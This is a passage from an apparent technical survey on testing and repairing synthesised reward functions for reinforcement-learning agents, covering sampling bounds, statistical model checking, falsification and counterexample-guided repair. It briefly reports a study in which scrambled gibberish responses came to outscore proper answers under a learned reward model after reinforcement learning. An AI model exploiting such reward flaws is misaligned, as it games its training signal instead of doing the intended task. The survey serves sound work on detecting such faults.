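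For example, suppose the difference in returns lies between −10 and 10, the margin is 2, and each constraint uses 100 pairs of rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality then gives η = 0.135, and the limit rises only from 1 to 1.16 per cent. With a margin of 0.2, the same result would require 10,000 pairs per constraint. The argument also fails if the designer simulates the acceptable policy once and reuses the estimate for every constraint, because an error in that estimate would shift all the constraints in the same direction.

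The constraints are no longer independent when the designer adds some in response to earlier results, for instance after a search for counterexamples. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (Fathi and Lee, 2026) shows where current work on constraint sampling sets the boundary between independent and dependent constraints. The paper covers value functions rather than rewards and assumes known transition probabilities, but its reasoning about the sample applies to any linear program.

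Fathi and Lee combine random constraints with a hand-picked set. The hand-picked set doesn't weaken the guarantee if the designer fixes it before drawing the random ones, because it only narrows the range of permitted weights, so a designer could include every layout known to be important. Fathi and Lee also compute new features from the previous solution, which depends on the old sample, so they draw a fresh sample each time. A fresh sample is also needed if a designer invents a reward feature after studying the sampled constraints. No fresh sample is needed when a solver loads constraints from a fixed sample a few at a time, adding those its current solution violates, because it reaches the same solution as if it had loaded them all.

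The sample size in Fathi and Lee's method comes from a 2006 bound, which would require about 24,000 constraints in the example with 20 unknowns. Fathi and Lee relax the requirement to sample from the optimal policy's states. They allow another distribution, but the error grows with a factor that measures how badly it underrepresents the states where that policy's constraints fail. A simple version of this holds for rewards. If no constraint is more than c times as likely in use as in the sampling distribution, the violation rate in use is at most c times the rate under the sampling distribution. When the robot moves to a building where long detours are 100 times as common, c is at least 100, so a 1 per cent limit under the sampling distribution guarantees nothing about the violation rate in the new building.

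### Testing after fitting

A test on fresh draws needs no assumptions about how the reward was produced. By the calculation behind the rule of three, with the allowed chance of error set to one in a million instead of 0.05, 1,375 draws without a violation are enough to put the violation probability below 1 per cent. That is about a fifth of the 6,764 constraints for fitting.

The number of features does not affect the result of the test because the reward is fixed before the draws, so each draw is a simple trial with the same chance of failure. During fitting, the program chooses the weights after the constraints are drawn, and each additional unknown gives it another way to fit that particular sample. For d = 1, Campi and Garatti's sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same answer as for the test.

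The two sample sizes give different kinds of assurance, however. Using 4,868 constraints guarantees in advance that fitting will probably succeed. Testing on 1,375 draws helps only if the reward passes, and a reward that is good enough can still fail. A reward with a violation rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would pass this test only about once in 1,000 attempts. Even a reward fitted to 4,868 constraints, if 20 of them are support constraints, has only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing.

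*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) builds such strict tests into the synthesis. Its first algorithm fits a solution to a small sample and tests it on fresh draws. If the test finds a violation, the algorithm starts again with a larger sample. The last permitted round uses a full-sized sample and no test. With ten rounds and the figures used above, the first fit needs about 500 constraints and each test needs between 1,649 and 1,671 draws, depending on the round. The tests need more than 1,375 draws because of the repeated attempts, and their size again does not depend on the number of unknowns. The designer has to redraw both samples in every round. Chamanbaz and colleagues caution that the worst case can take more work than a single large fit. Given the 0.7 per cent figure, this worst case would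 probably be common for programs with many support constraints.

Calafiore's repetitive scenario design tolerates some violations in the test:

1. Draw N constraints and fit a solution.
2. Draw a much larger fresh set and count the violations.
3. Accept the solution if their share is at most a threshold ε′, set somewhat below ε. Otherwise discard everything and return to the first step.

This saves time because checking an inequality takes much less computation than including it in an optimisation. In an example from control engineering with 11 unknowns, Calafiore wanted a violation rate of at most 0.5 per cent with an error probability of 10⁻¹². A single fit would have needed 10,440 constraints. The repetitive version used 2,000 for fitting and 63,000 for testing, with a threshold of 0.35 per cent. The theoretical upper bound on the average number of rounds was 9.64, but 100 trial runs averaged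 1.27. The mean computing time was 224 seconds, compared with 2,790 for the single fit. In a second example, a linear program with eight unknowns, the time fell from 50 seconds to 6.4.

The guarantee accounts for a bad solution having several chances to pass. But the 63,000 test draws do not achieve the intended error probability of 10⁻¹². Calafiore chose that number with a shortcut formula that appears to be missing a factor of one half on the test draws. With the example's numbers, the paper's general bound gives an error probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and reaching 10⁻¹² would take about 105,000 test draws. The method would still be far faster than the single fit, since checking the original 63,000 took about three seconds.

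These procedures judge a solution by its test alone and ignore what the fit revealed. In *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, Shang and You (2019) combine the test result with the number of support constraints. Their example is an aircraft controller with 18 unknowns, 500 constraints for fitting and 500 for validation, at an error probability of one in a million. In one run, the fit had three support constraints and the validation found two violations. The limits on the violation rate were:

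| Information used | Limit |
|---|---|
| Number of unknowns and sample size | 8.89% |
| Three support constraints | 4.86% |
| Two violations in validation | 3.76% |
| Support constraints and validation together | 2.68% |

Over 2,000 runs, the solutions never had more than eight support constraints. Synthesised rewards can also have fewer support constraints than unknowns, because the limits on the weights are not part of the sample. The lava grid program had four unknowns (three weights and the margin), and the lava penalty ended at its limit of 1. If the designer had sampled the constraints there, at most three would normally have been support constraints.

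The combined limit is valid for one fit followed by one validation. Shang and You rule out repeating the validation until the result looks satisfactory, even with a different solution. Their error probability is an average over all possible outcomes of the two samples, so among the runs with exactly three support constraints and two violations, more than one in a million may exceed 2.68 per cent.

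## What does testing a trained agent's behaviour reveal about its reward?

The checks described so far compare policies under the candidate reward and need no trained agent. A designer can also train an agent on the reward, run it many times and count how often it breaks the task's requirement. This measures the failure rate of a single policy, and the designer must then work out how much of that rate is due to the reward.

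### Turning a requirement into a test

Statistical model checking began as a way to verify systems in which events happen at random. Numerical model checkers compute the probability that such a system meets a requirement, but the computation becomes too large when the system has too many states. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed simulating the system instead. Their procedure generates random runs, checks whether each one satisfies a formula, and decides whether enough of them do. The user sets a limit α on the probability of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, and a limit β on the probability of accepting one that does not.

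The formula comes from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One of its operators is "until". The formula φ₁ U≤t φ₂ is true of a run if φ₂ becomes true within t units of time and φ₁ holds at every moment before that. For the delivery robot, a designer could write

Pr≥0.99 ( dry U≤100 delivered )

This means that the robot has a probability of at least 99 per cent of delivering the parcel within 100 steps and staying dry until then. Each run starts with a random layout that offers both a wet and a dry route. A limit of 100 steps is enough for any dry route, because a route without loops on a grid of 100 cells has at most 99 steps. The limit also guarantees that every run ends in a pass or a fail. The formula requires delivery as well as staying dry because otherwise a robot that never moved would pass.

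Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, warn that the method does not work for models that leave some choices open, because these models don't specify which probability distribution the simulator should sample. An environment without a policy leaves every action open. A trained agent makes these choices, so the designer can simulate the agent and the environment together, but the result applies only to that agent.

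*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) estimates the probability instead of testing it against a threshold. The number of runs is computed in advance as 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the estimate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives about 949,000 runs. Under the Okamoto bound, an eighth as many are enough.

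APMC's developers tried the tool on a standard problem in which n philosophers at a table share n forks. With 20 philosophers, the numerical model checker PRISM took 137 seconds and APMC took 387. With 25, the model had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while APMC took nine. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but APMC, which stores only one run at a time, checked a model with 100 in a little over two hours.

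### The sequential probability ratio test

Younes and Simmons didn't fix the number of runs in advance. They used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald had developed, and which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The designer chooses two failure rates, for example 1 per cent as good enough and 2 per cent as too high. Rates between the two form the indifference region, where the designer accepts either verdict. After each run, the test computes the ratio

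L = (probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 2%) / (probability of the same results if it is 1%)

A clean run multiplies L by 0.98/0.99, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, or 2. The test then applies these rules:

- If L is at most β/(1 − α), accept the agent.
- If L is at least (1 − β)/α, reject it.
- Otherwise, run the agent again.

Both the 2002 paper and Legay and Delahaye's overview print the two verdicts the wrong way round, so anyone who copied the rule from either would accept the bad agents and reject the good ones.

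With α = β = 0.05, the test accepts when L falls to 1/19 and rejects when L reaches 19. If no run fails, acceptance takes n runs, where

n × ln(0.99/0.98) ≥ ln 19, so n ≥ 2.9444/0.010152 = 290.02

The agent therefore passes after 291 clean runs in a row. Each failure means it needs about 68 more clean runs. Five failures within the first 56 runs are enough to reject it.

The average number of runs depends on the true failure rate. By Wald's approximation, the average is about 310 for a robot that plans perfectly and fails in 0.1 per cent of layouts, and about 850 for one that fails in 1 per cent. It peaks at roughly 1,230 when the true rate is about 1.4 per cent. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need about 1,570.

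The thresholds are approximate. They keep the sum of the two error probabilities within α + β, but one can slightly exceed its own limit, reaching at most 5.3 per cent in this case. In practice the errors are usually below their limits. Legay and Delahaye report an example with limits of 20 and 10 per cent, in which 10,000 simulated tests gave error rates of 17.5 and 8.2 per cent.

A pass is evidence that the failure rate is below 2 per cent, but not that it is below 1 per cent. The error limits do not apply between these two rates, in the indifference region, so an agent that fails 1.5 per cent of the time could easily get either verdict. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* (Younes, 2006) presents a test that bounds the probability of error for every true failure rate by sometimes answering "undecided".

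*PyDSMC*, a 2025 tool by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, applies statistical model checking to trained agents in any environment built on Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning. Users can measure the total reward, the probability of reaching a goal or a property they define. The tool reports a confidence interval and offers both sound methods and the usual normal approximations.

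By default, PyDSMC keeps running the agent until the error is at most 5 per cent of the estimate, at 95 per cent confidence. For a success rate of 98 per cent, this allows an error of almost 5 percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. The designer can set an absolute error instead. Measuring a failure rate of 0.1 per cent directly with the default setting would take about 1.5 million runs.

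### A faulty reward or incomplete training?

An agent may fail because the reward favours the wrong behaviour or because training did not find the behaviour that the reward favours. Experiments by Gros and colleagues show how much training alone can matter. They trained agents on three standard benchmarks and ran separate tests throughout. On two of the benchmarks, a car-racing problem and a grid world, the version of the agent with the best training score performed substantially worse than the version that did best in the tests, although both came from the same training run and the same reward. Most of the training scores lay outside the confidence intervals from the tests.

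To find the cause of a failure, the designer can compare the agent's policy with an acceptable one under the candidate reward:

1. Save the environment in which the agent failed, and run the agent there again. If the robot's wheels slip, even an acceptable policy sometimes ends up in the water, so a single failure may be bad luck.
2. Find the best acceptable policy available for that environment, for instance with a route planner that avoids wet cells.
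3. Estimate the expected return of both policies under the candidate reward, with paired rollouts if the environment is random.
4. Blame the reward if the agent's policy earns at least as much as the acceptable one. If it earns less, put this failure down to training.

In the first case, the reward is at fault because an unacceptable policy earns at least as much as an acceptable one, which breaks a task constraint. Ties count as violations here, unlike in the robot example, because a tie gives the agent no reason to stay dry. In the second case, the agent would have earned more by behaving acceptably, so an agent that had learned to maximise the reward would not have followed this policy.

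In the robot example, driving through the short wet strip earns 2 points less than taking the dry route, so if the robot does it, the fault is in its training. In the other layout, driving through the long strip earns 3 points more than going round it, so the fault is in the reward.

Even when a failure is due to training, the reward may also be wrong. Suppose a robot in the second layout wanders for 12 steps and crosses one wet cell on the way. It earns 10 − 12 − 6 = −8, which is less than the dry route's −7, so the comparison suggests that training is at fault. Yet the reward is wrong in this layout too, because going straight through the puddle would earn −4, more than the dry route. The designer can catch such cases by improving the failing policy before the comparison, here by replacing the robot's route with the shortest one through the water.

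For the imperfect robot described earlier, only about five in 100 failures would come from the reward. The designer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one of these. Sampling constraints directly would take as many samples to find a violation, so behavioural testing doesn't make rare faults in the reward easier to find.

### Other policies under the same reward

Even if an agent passes every test, training on the same reward with a different random seed, for longer or with another algorithm could produce an agent that behaves differently. For example, if two routes earn exactly the same reward, one agent may settle on the dry route and another on the wet one.

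The most direct remedy is to train several agents and test each of them. Each trained agent is only one sample, however many times the designer runs it. If ten agents trained with different seeds all pass, the share of seeds that produce a bad agent could still be as high as an upper limit of 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering this limit to 5 per cent takes 59 agents, all passing, even if the tests make no errors. The limit also applies only to the training method that produced the agents, and training without long detours could hide the same fault in all of them.

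Researchers in model checking have developed ways to examine many policies without training an agent for each. They designed these methods to find the best or worst behaviour a system allows, so applying them to a synthesised reward takes some adaptation.

**Sampling schedulers.** In this field, a policy is called a "scheduler" or "strategy". A table listing the action for every state would be too long for a large system, so Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, represent each scheduler by a single whole number. Whenever a simulation reaches a choice, a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random, combines the scheduler's number with the states visited so far. The result determines the action. The same number always leads to the same choice after the same history, so it defines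 a complete scheduler. A typical implementation can sample from about 10¹⁹ schedulers.

The designer can sample M schedulers, estimate the expected reward of each and check whether those that earn the most also break the requirement. Because the designer picks the best of many estimates, each scheduler needs more runs than it would on its own. For probabilities, Legay and colleagues use the bound

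N ≥ ln( 2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)) ) / (2ε²)

For an error of ε = 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), 1,000 schedulers need about 53,000 runs each, whereas a single scheduler needs 18,445 under the Okamoto bound. Legay and colleagues save runs with "smart sampling", which gives every scheduler a short trial, discards the worse half and divides the next batch of runs among the rest, repeating until the estimates are precise enough.

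The method works poorly when good schedulers are rare. In the layout with the short wet strip, 323 direct routes of eight steps lead through the water, and 182 dry routes of 12 steps lead around it. Suppose a random scheduler picks one of eight directions at every step, and the robot stays where it is if a move would take it off the grid. The scheduler then follows a direct route with probability 323/8⁸, or about 1 in 52,000, and one of the shortest dry routes with probability 182/8¹², or about 1 in 380 million. A sample of a million schedulers would almost certainly contain a direct route, and would probably contain no dry route that earns more. The designer might then wrongly conclude that the reward favours the water. Adding a known acceptable policy to the comparison prevents this mistake.

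*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several objectives at once. The extended method searches for the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A designer could use the candidate reward as one objective and the probability of entering water as the other. The front would then show how much reward a policy can earn at each probability of failure.

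For every sampled strategy, the method computes a confidence interval for each objective, and these intervals form a box. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the error probability so that all the boxes are correct at once with the stated confidence. Some strategy can then do at least as well as the worst corner of each box. If such a corner combines near-certain failure with a higher return than the best acceptable policy, the reward is flawed.

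Finding no such corner proves nothing, because a sample can always miss the best strategies. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling in constant memory, and they offer no guarantee in the other direction after a finite time. Their method also requires every run to end eventually under any strategy. The robot's runs meet this requirement because they are limited to 100 steps.

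**Bounds over all policies.** In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of scheduler sampling, that it gives only a lower bound on the highest probability any policy can achieve. They also show how to obtain an upper bound, even when the algorithm can only sample the system's transitions. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it is close to the true value with high probability.

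The first such algorithms were impractically slow. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes one from 2014 that, even on some systems with 12 states, would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. The paper's own algorithm counts how often each action led from one state to another and uses the counts to compute cautious bounds on the transition probabilities. It then works backwards from the target states to bound the highest probability of reaching them. These bounds were often reasonably precise within minutes. The algorithm chooses actions that look best according to the current bounds, so it can leave irrelevant parts of the system unexplored.

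The guarantee requires a known lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. Without this limit, no amount of sampling could establish with confidence that a region has no way out. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 10 per cent, trying an action 66 times will reveal any given one of its transitions with more than 99.9 per cent probability. The algorithm also has to store counts for every state and action it tries, so it uses far more memory than scheduler sampling.

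In *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) use a version of Q-learning to check whether any policy meets a requirement with a probability above a given threshold. For each action in each state, the algorithm keeps an interval for the highest probability of meeting the requirement after taking that action. It always tries the action with the highest upper limit next, since either the action is good or more samples will lower its limit. It returns "yes" once the lower limit of some action in the start state exceeds the threshold, and "no" once every upper limit there is below it.

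Wang and colleagues do not need an indifference region, but they assume that the best achievable probability does not exactly equal the threshold. For a single-step requirement, they bound the probability of a wrong answer by δ times the number of actions, where δ is the error probability of each interval. However, their algorithm recomputes an ordinary Hoeffding interval after every sample and stops as soon as the answer looks clear, so the true error probability can exceed this bound when the best achievable probability is close to the threshold. Using confidence sequences instead would avoid this problem.

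Ashok's and Wang's methods cover every policy, including those that earn very little reward. In any layout with a puddle within reach, some policy drives the robot into it, so the maximum probability of entering water is 1 whatever the reward. To learn about the reward, the designer first has to remove every action that is not optimal under it. The check then shows whether any optimal policy enters the water. If the wet and dry routes earn the same reward, both remain and the maximum probability is still 1, even if every agent trained so far has stayed dry.

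This requires the value of every action under the candidate reward, but in a large environment the designer has only estimates of these values. An error in the estimates can wrongly exclude an optimal action and so hide a bad policy, or keep a suboptimal one and so raise a false alarm.

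## How does adversarial search find behaviour that a reward wrongly prefers?

When a reward ranks the routes wrongly in 1 layout out of 1,000, a designer who draws layouts at random has to check 1,000 on average to find one that shows the fault. Falsification uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next, so it can find a rare fault much sooner. A counterexample proves that the fault exists but doesn't show how common it is.

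### Falsification as an optimisation problem

The designer fixes an environment, the weights w of the candidate reward, and an acceptable policy π₀, such as the robot's shortest dry route. Among the unacceptable policies, the search looks for the policy π with the largest value of

w · (μ(π) − μ(π₀))

This is how much more π earns than the acceptable policy. If the result is zero or more, π is a counterexample. (For the robot, ties again do not count, so the result has to be above zero.) If the task accepts several policies, the search can compare π with the one that earns least, because every acceptable policy has to beat every unacceptable one.

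In a fixed environment, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, except that the agent must do something the designer doesn't want. The designer can add a one-off bonus of, say, 1,000 for the first wet cell the robot enters, and subtract it before comparing returns. The bonus is larger than any difference in return between two routes of up to 100 steps, so the best policy enters the water if it can. Among the wet routes, it picks the one with the highest original reward. The search therefore finds no counterexample in the layout with the short strip, but in the layout with the long strip it finds the direct route through the water.

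Searching over single trajectories takes less computation than searching over policies, because the return of a known trajectory is a sum that needs no averaging. One wrongly ranked pair is a counterexample if the task is an ordering of trajectories, but not if the task concerns policies and the robot's wheels slip. In that case, a lucky run through the water can have a higher return than an unlucky dry run even when the dry policy has the higher average return.

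The designer can also search over environments or start states and solve for the best acceptable and unacceptable policies in each one. Some faults only appear this way. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass. She never considers lava, so the robot may drive into it. The environments she had in mind contained no lava, so testing more policies in them would not have exposed the omission.

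### Finding a bad layout for the delivery robot

The robot's reward fails when the detour d exceeds the penalty of 6, so a search over layouts should maximise d. A simple method is hill climbing, which tries switching each cell on its own between dry and wet, keeps the switch that raises d most, and repeats.

Suppose the search starts from the layout with six wet rows, where d = 4. It tries changing each of the 98 cells other than the start and the goal. The best change extends the strip to the seventh row, which lengthens the dry route to 14 steps and raises d to 6. After another 98 trials, the search extends the strip to the eighth row. The dry route now takes 16 steps and earns −6, while the direct route through the water still earns −4. With d = 8, this layout is a counterexample, which the search found in 196 trials. A set of 196 random draws would have had an 18 per cent chance of including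 a violation.

The search has to skip layouts without a dry route. Otherwise it would extend the strip to all ten rows and make d infinite, even though the task places no constraint on such a layout.

Hill climbing worked quickly here because the first layout already had a detour. On an empty floor with the same start and goal, no single wet cell lengthens the shortest dry route, so none of the 98 changes raises d above zero. The usual remedy is to restart from many random layouts and keep the best result.

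A finer score also helps. The empty floor has 323 direct routes of eight steps. As a wet strip grows down the middle column from the top, the number of these routes that stay dry falls to 242, then 98, 17 and 1, while d remains at zero. The fifth wet cell removes the last dry route, and d rises to 2. If the search breaks ties in d by the number of dry routes left, it can make progress from the first wet cell.

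### Robustness scores

Research on falsification has a general way of building such scores. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a run, which gives a search no hint of how close the run came to breaking it. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The score follows the structure of the formula:

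- For a basic condition such as "the gap is at least 2 metres", the score is the distance to the limit. A gap of 7 metres scores 5.
- "Not A" has the score of A with the sign reversed.
- "A or B" takes the higher of the two scores, and "A and B" the lower.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score that A has at any time in the run.

If a car must stay at least 2 metres from the car ahead, a car whose smallest gap is 7 metres and one whose smallest gap is 2.2 metres both meet the requirement. Their scores are their margins above the limit, 5 and 0.2, so the search explores traffic like the second car's because it is closer to a violation.

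One way to minimise the score is the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from a broad probability distribution.
2. Simulate each one and compute its robustness.
3. Keep the few scenarios with the lowest scores.
4. Fit the distribution to these scenarios and draw the next batch from it.

The batches concentrate on the region where the system comes closest to failing. Wang, Nair and Althoff chose this method because it had outperformed plain Monte Carlo sampling on five benchmarks.

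When the reward itself is under test, the robustness score can be the value of the acceptable policy minus the value of the best unacceptable one. For the delivery robot, this is p − d. Temporal logic can still define which policies are unacceptable.

### Learned adversaries

A search can also use reinforcement learning to train an adversary. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, point out that ordinary falsification returns a fixed sequence of moves, which may fail when the starting position changes. A learned adversary is a policy, so it can respond to what the tested system does.

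In Qin and colleagues' simplest test, an adversary had to catch an agent programmed to flee on a 4 by 4 grid. The trained adversary succeeded from 163 of the 240 starting positions (68 per cent), compared with about 10 per cent for random adversaries. On a 10 by 10 grid, it succeeded from 9 per cent of positions without further training, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random adversary. This suggests that a designer who changes the reward repeatedly could start each search with the adversary from the previous round, though Qin and colleagues changed the tested agent and its surroundings, not a reward.

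Adversaries need limits, or they find trivial failures. In a pursuit game on a grid, for example, an adversary that could jump onto the fleeing agent's cell would always win. Qin and colleagues therefore write the adversary's rules in temporal logic and rank them by priority. The adversary earns the score for causing a failure only if it has followed all of these rules.

In *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021) tested a cruise controller, excluding starting positions from which no driver could avoid a crash. A learned adversary without prior knowledge and a search based on a simplified model both settled on the obvious scenario, in which the car ahead immediately brakes as hard as it can. When the researchers combined learning with prior knowledge, they found a less obvious crash after about 16 seconds, with a higher violation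 score. They attribute the difference to the score's many local maxima, which can trap a search before it reaches the worst case.

### Results on trained agents

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combined falsification with model checking in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They tested trained agents on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated insulin-dosing task. They first used recorded runs to build a small graph summarising each agent's behaviour, which they checked with the model checker Storm. They then started the search from the states with the highest estimated risk. Where five learned models agreed closely, suggesting that the recorded data already covered the situation, the search altered the state to make it less familiar.

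With a budget of 100 runs, the search reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, while Storm found between 5 and 11 in each task. Le and colleagues then added a safety shield, which hands control to a more cautious policy when an action looks risky. Storm then found no violations in the two navigation tasks, but the search still reported 63 and 57, because the graph Storm checked had left out behaviour that the search could reach.

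The published pseudocode counts a run as a violation when a learned estimate of risk crosses a threshold, whether or not the agent hits anything, so some of the 94 violations may be false alarms. The counts also do not mean that the agent fails 94 per cent of the time, because the search chose the riskiest states and altered them further.

These experiments tested policies, so a designer would still have to compare returns to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. Searches against learned reward models, which score text, come closer to testing a reward. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), 1.125 per cent of scrambled responses outscored a proper reference answer before reinforcement learning, and 100 per cent did afterwards.

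In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) searched for environments in which a designed reward leads to the wrong behaviour. Each reward was a weighted sum of six features for a simulated car changing lanes. They assumed the car plans well, so any bad behaviour comes from the weights. Their method treats each reward the designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. It keeps a large set of possible weightings that fit this evidence, and proposes the environment that should narrow the set most. The designer revises the reward for the new environment, and the process repeats.

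Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution tried this method and two alternatives, one that proposed random environments and one that proposed those with the densest traffic. The researchers then counted seven kinds of failure, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments the experts had not worked on. The rewards designed with He and Dragan's method produced the fewest failures. Dense traffic was a poor test because the experts' earlier rewards often handled it already, whereas a nearly empty road with two other cars could cause a crash. Some of the proposed environments exposed near misses that none of the seven failure counts included.

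### Turning counterexamples into constraints

A synthesised reward allows a more automatic repair, because a counterexample has the same form as the constraints in the linear program:

1. Solve the program for the weights.
2. Search for a counterexample under these weights.
3. If the search finds one, add the constraint that its acceptable policy must beat its unacceptable policy.
4. Solve the program again with all the old constraints and the new one, and repeat the search.

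For the robot, the layout with d = 8 adds the constraint p ≥ 8. If the program picks the smallest penalty that works, p rises from 6 to 8. The next search might extend the strip to the ninth row, where d = 10, which would raise p again.

Abbeel and Ng's original apprenticeship learning algorithm already follows this pattern. It finds the weights under which an expert's behaviour beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats both steps. The algorithm stops when the margin is small enough, because the latest policies then have nearly the same feature expectations as the expert.

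*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) added a safety check to this loop. Whenever the best policy for the current weights is too dangerous, a model checker returns a set of unsafe paths whose total probability exceeds the permitted limit. The optimisation then seeks weights that score the safe policies found so far above the average features of these paths.

The problem appeared in an experiment on an 8 by 8 grid where one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations given to the learner avoided these cells. The resulting reward scored the unsafe cells like their neighbours, and its best policy entered them in 82.6 per cent of runs. Repairing the reward reduced this to 19.0 per cent when the permitted limit was 20 per cent, and to 4.2 per cent when the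 limit was 5 per cent. The model checker could compute these probabilities exactly because the grid has only 64 cells. In a larger environment, a search would have to replace it and could miss unsafe paths.

Other researchers keep the reward and retrain the policy on the counterexamples. Wang, Nair and Althoff did this for an automatic braking system and tested the policies on 28,037 recorded motorway scenarios held out of training. Policies trained without an adversary collided in 4.59 per cent of the scenarios. Training against a learned adversary reduced this to 2.70 per cent, and training against the falsifier reduced it to 0.015 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the learned adversary's search for situations in which the car earned little reward, which were not always dangerous. These results suggest that repairs can carry over to new scenarios, but a linear program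 with a few weights might respond differently from a neural network.

### When the loop ends

If the task has a finite number of constraints, the loop must end, because every new set of weights satisfies all the constraints found so far and each counterexample must therefore be new. The delivery robot's loop ends much sooner than the number of layouts would suggest. Each detour is a whole number of steps, at most 97 on this grid, and each round raises p by at least 1, so p can rise at most 91 times. A search that always found the longest possible detour would need only one repair.

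With continuous quantities, the loop can run forever. If detours could have any length up to 7, successive searches might find 6.5, 6.75, 6.875 and so on, and the penalty would creep towards 7 without reaching it. The designer can prevent this by ignoring violations smaller than some tolerance δ. Let c be the difference in feature expectations in a new constraint. The old weights w violate the constraint by at least δ, so c · w ≤ −δ. All later weights w′ satisfy it, so c · w′ ≥ 0. Subtracting gives

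c · (w′ − w) ≥ δ

If the absolute values of the entries of c always sum to at most L, at least one weight must differ by δ/L or more between w and w′, so no two rounds can produce nearly the same weights. If all k weights lie between −1 and 1, there can be at most (1 + 2L/δ)ᵏ sets of weights this far apart, so the loop ends. This worst-case bound is large, at about 8 million rounds for three features and δ/L = 0.01.

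The loop can also end in failure. If the largest possible margin falls to zero, no weights on these features satisfy all the constraints strictly, and the designer has to add a feature or change the task. A new feature, or a new kind of environment such as one with lava, adds an unknown, so the count starts again. For many systems, in He and Dragan's words, revising the reward is "a never ending process", because the real world keeps producing situations nobody foresaw.

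Designers often stop when their search no longer succeeds. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), researchers added about 1,000 adversarial examples to a reward model's training data, retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked, although a different attack might still have succeeded.

### Rerunning a counterexample on fresh seeds

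When the returns are estimates, a search tends to pick the candidates whose random errors favour the water. Suppose the robot's wheels slip and a search compares the two routes in 1,000 layouts. In every layout, the dry route's average return is 1 point higher, so the reward ranks the routes correctly everywhere. If the difference in return has a variance of 1.8, as in the earlier example with paired seeds, seven pairs of rollouts per layout give a standard error of about 0.5. If the errors are also roughly normal, about 24 layouts will appear to favour the water, the most extreme by about 0.6 points.

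The designer should therefore keep the layout and both policies fixed and rerun the simulation with new random seeds. The new estimate has no such bias, because the search did not use these seeds to choose the layout. With 100 new pairs, the standard error is 0.13, and the estimate will almost certainly be close to the true lead of 1 point for the dry route. If the designer reruns the ten most promising candidates, each should get a tenth of the permitted error probability.

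This step should come before the repair, because a false counterexample would add a constraint that the task does not contain, and the program would distort the weights to satisfy it. Even for a real counterexample, the constraint should use the feature expectations from the rerun, since those from the search exaggerate the fault.

### Testing the repaired reward

The designer uses the counterexamples to repair the reward, but still needs a fresh random sample to test it, as after any synthesis. This sample must not influence the search or the decision when to stop. If the designer uses a violation found in the test to repair the reward again, the new version needs another fresh sample.

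*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits the design of a battery-charging controller between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a controller, and the verifier simulates it from randomly drawn starting conditions, including differences in manufacture and wear. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner splits the starting conditions into smaller regions and trains a separate controller for each. The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexample. The final guarantee holds with a stated probability, which comes from the independent random draws and not from the earlier counterexamples. A designer using this method should divide the error probability among the rounds, as for any repeated check.

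### Why an unsuccessful search gives no probability bound

The rule of three works because the chance that independent draws miss every violation depends only on the number of draws and the violation rate. In a directed search, this chance also depends on where the violations lie among the other layouts and how the search moves between them. Suppose 1 layout in 1,000 is bad. Hill climbing may find a bad layout within 200 trials if small changes lead towards one step by step, but at the same violation rate it may find none in a million trials if the neighbours of every bad layout all have d = 0.

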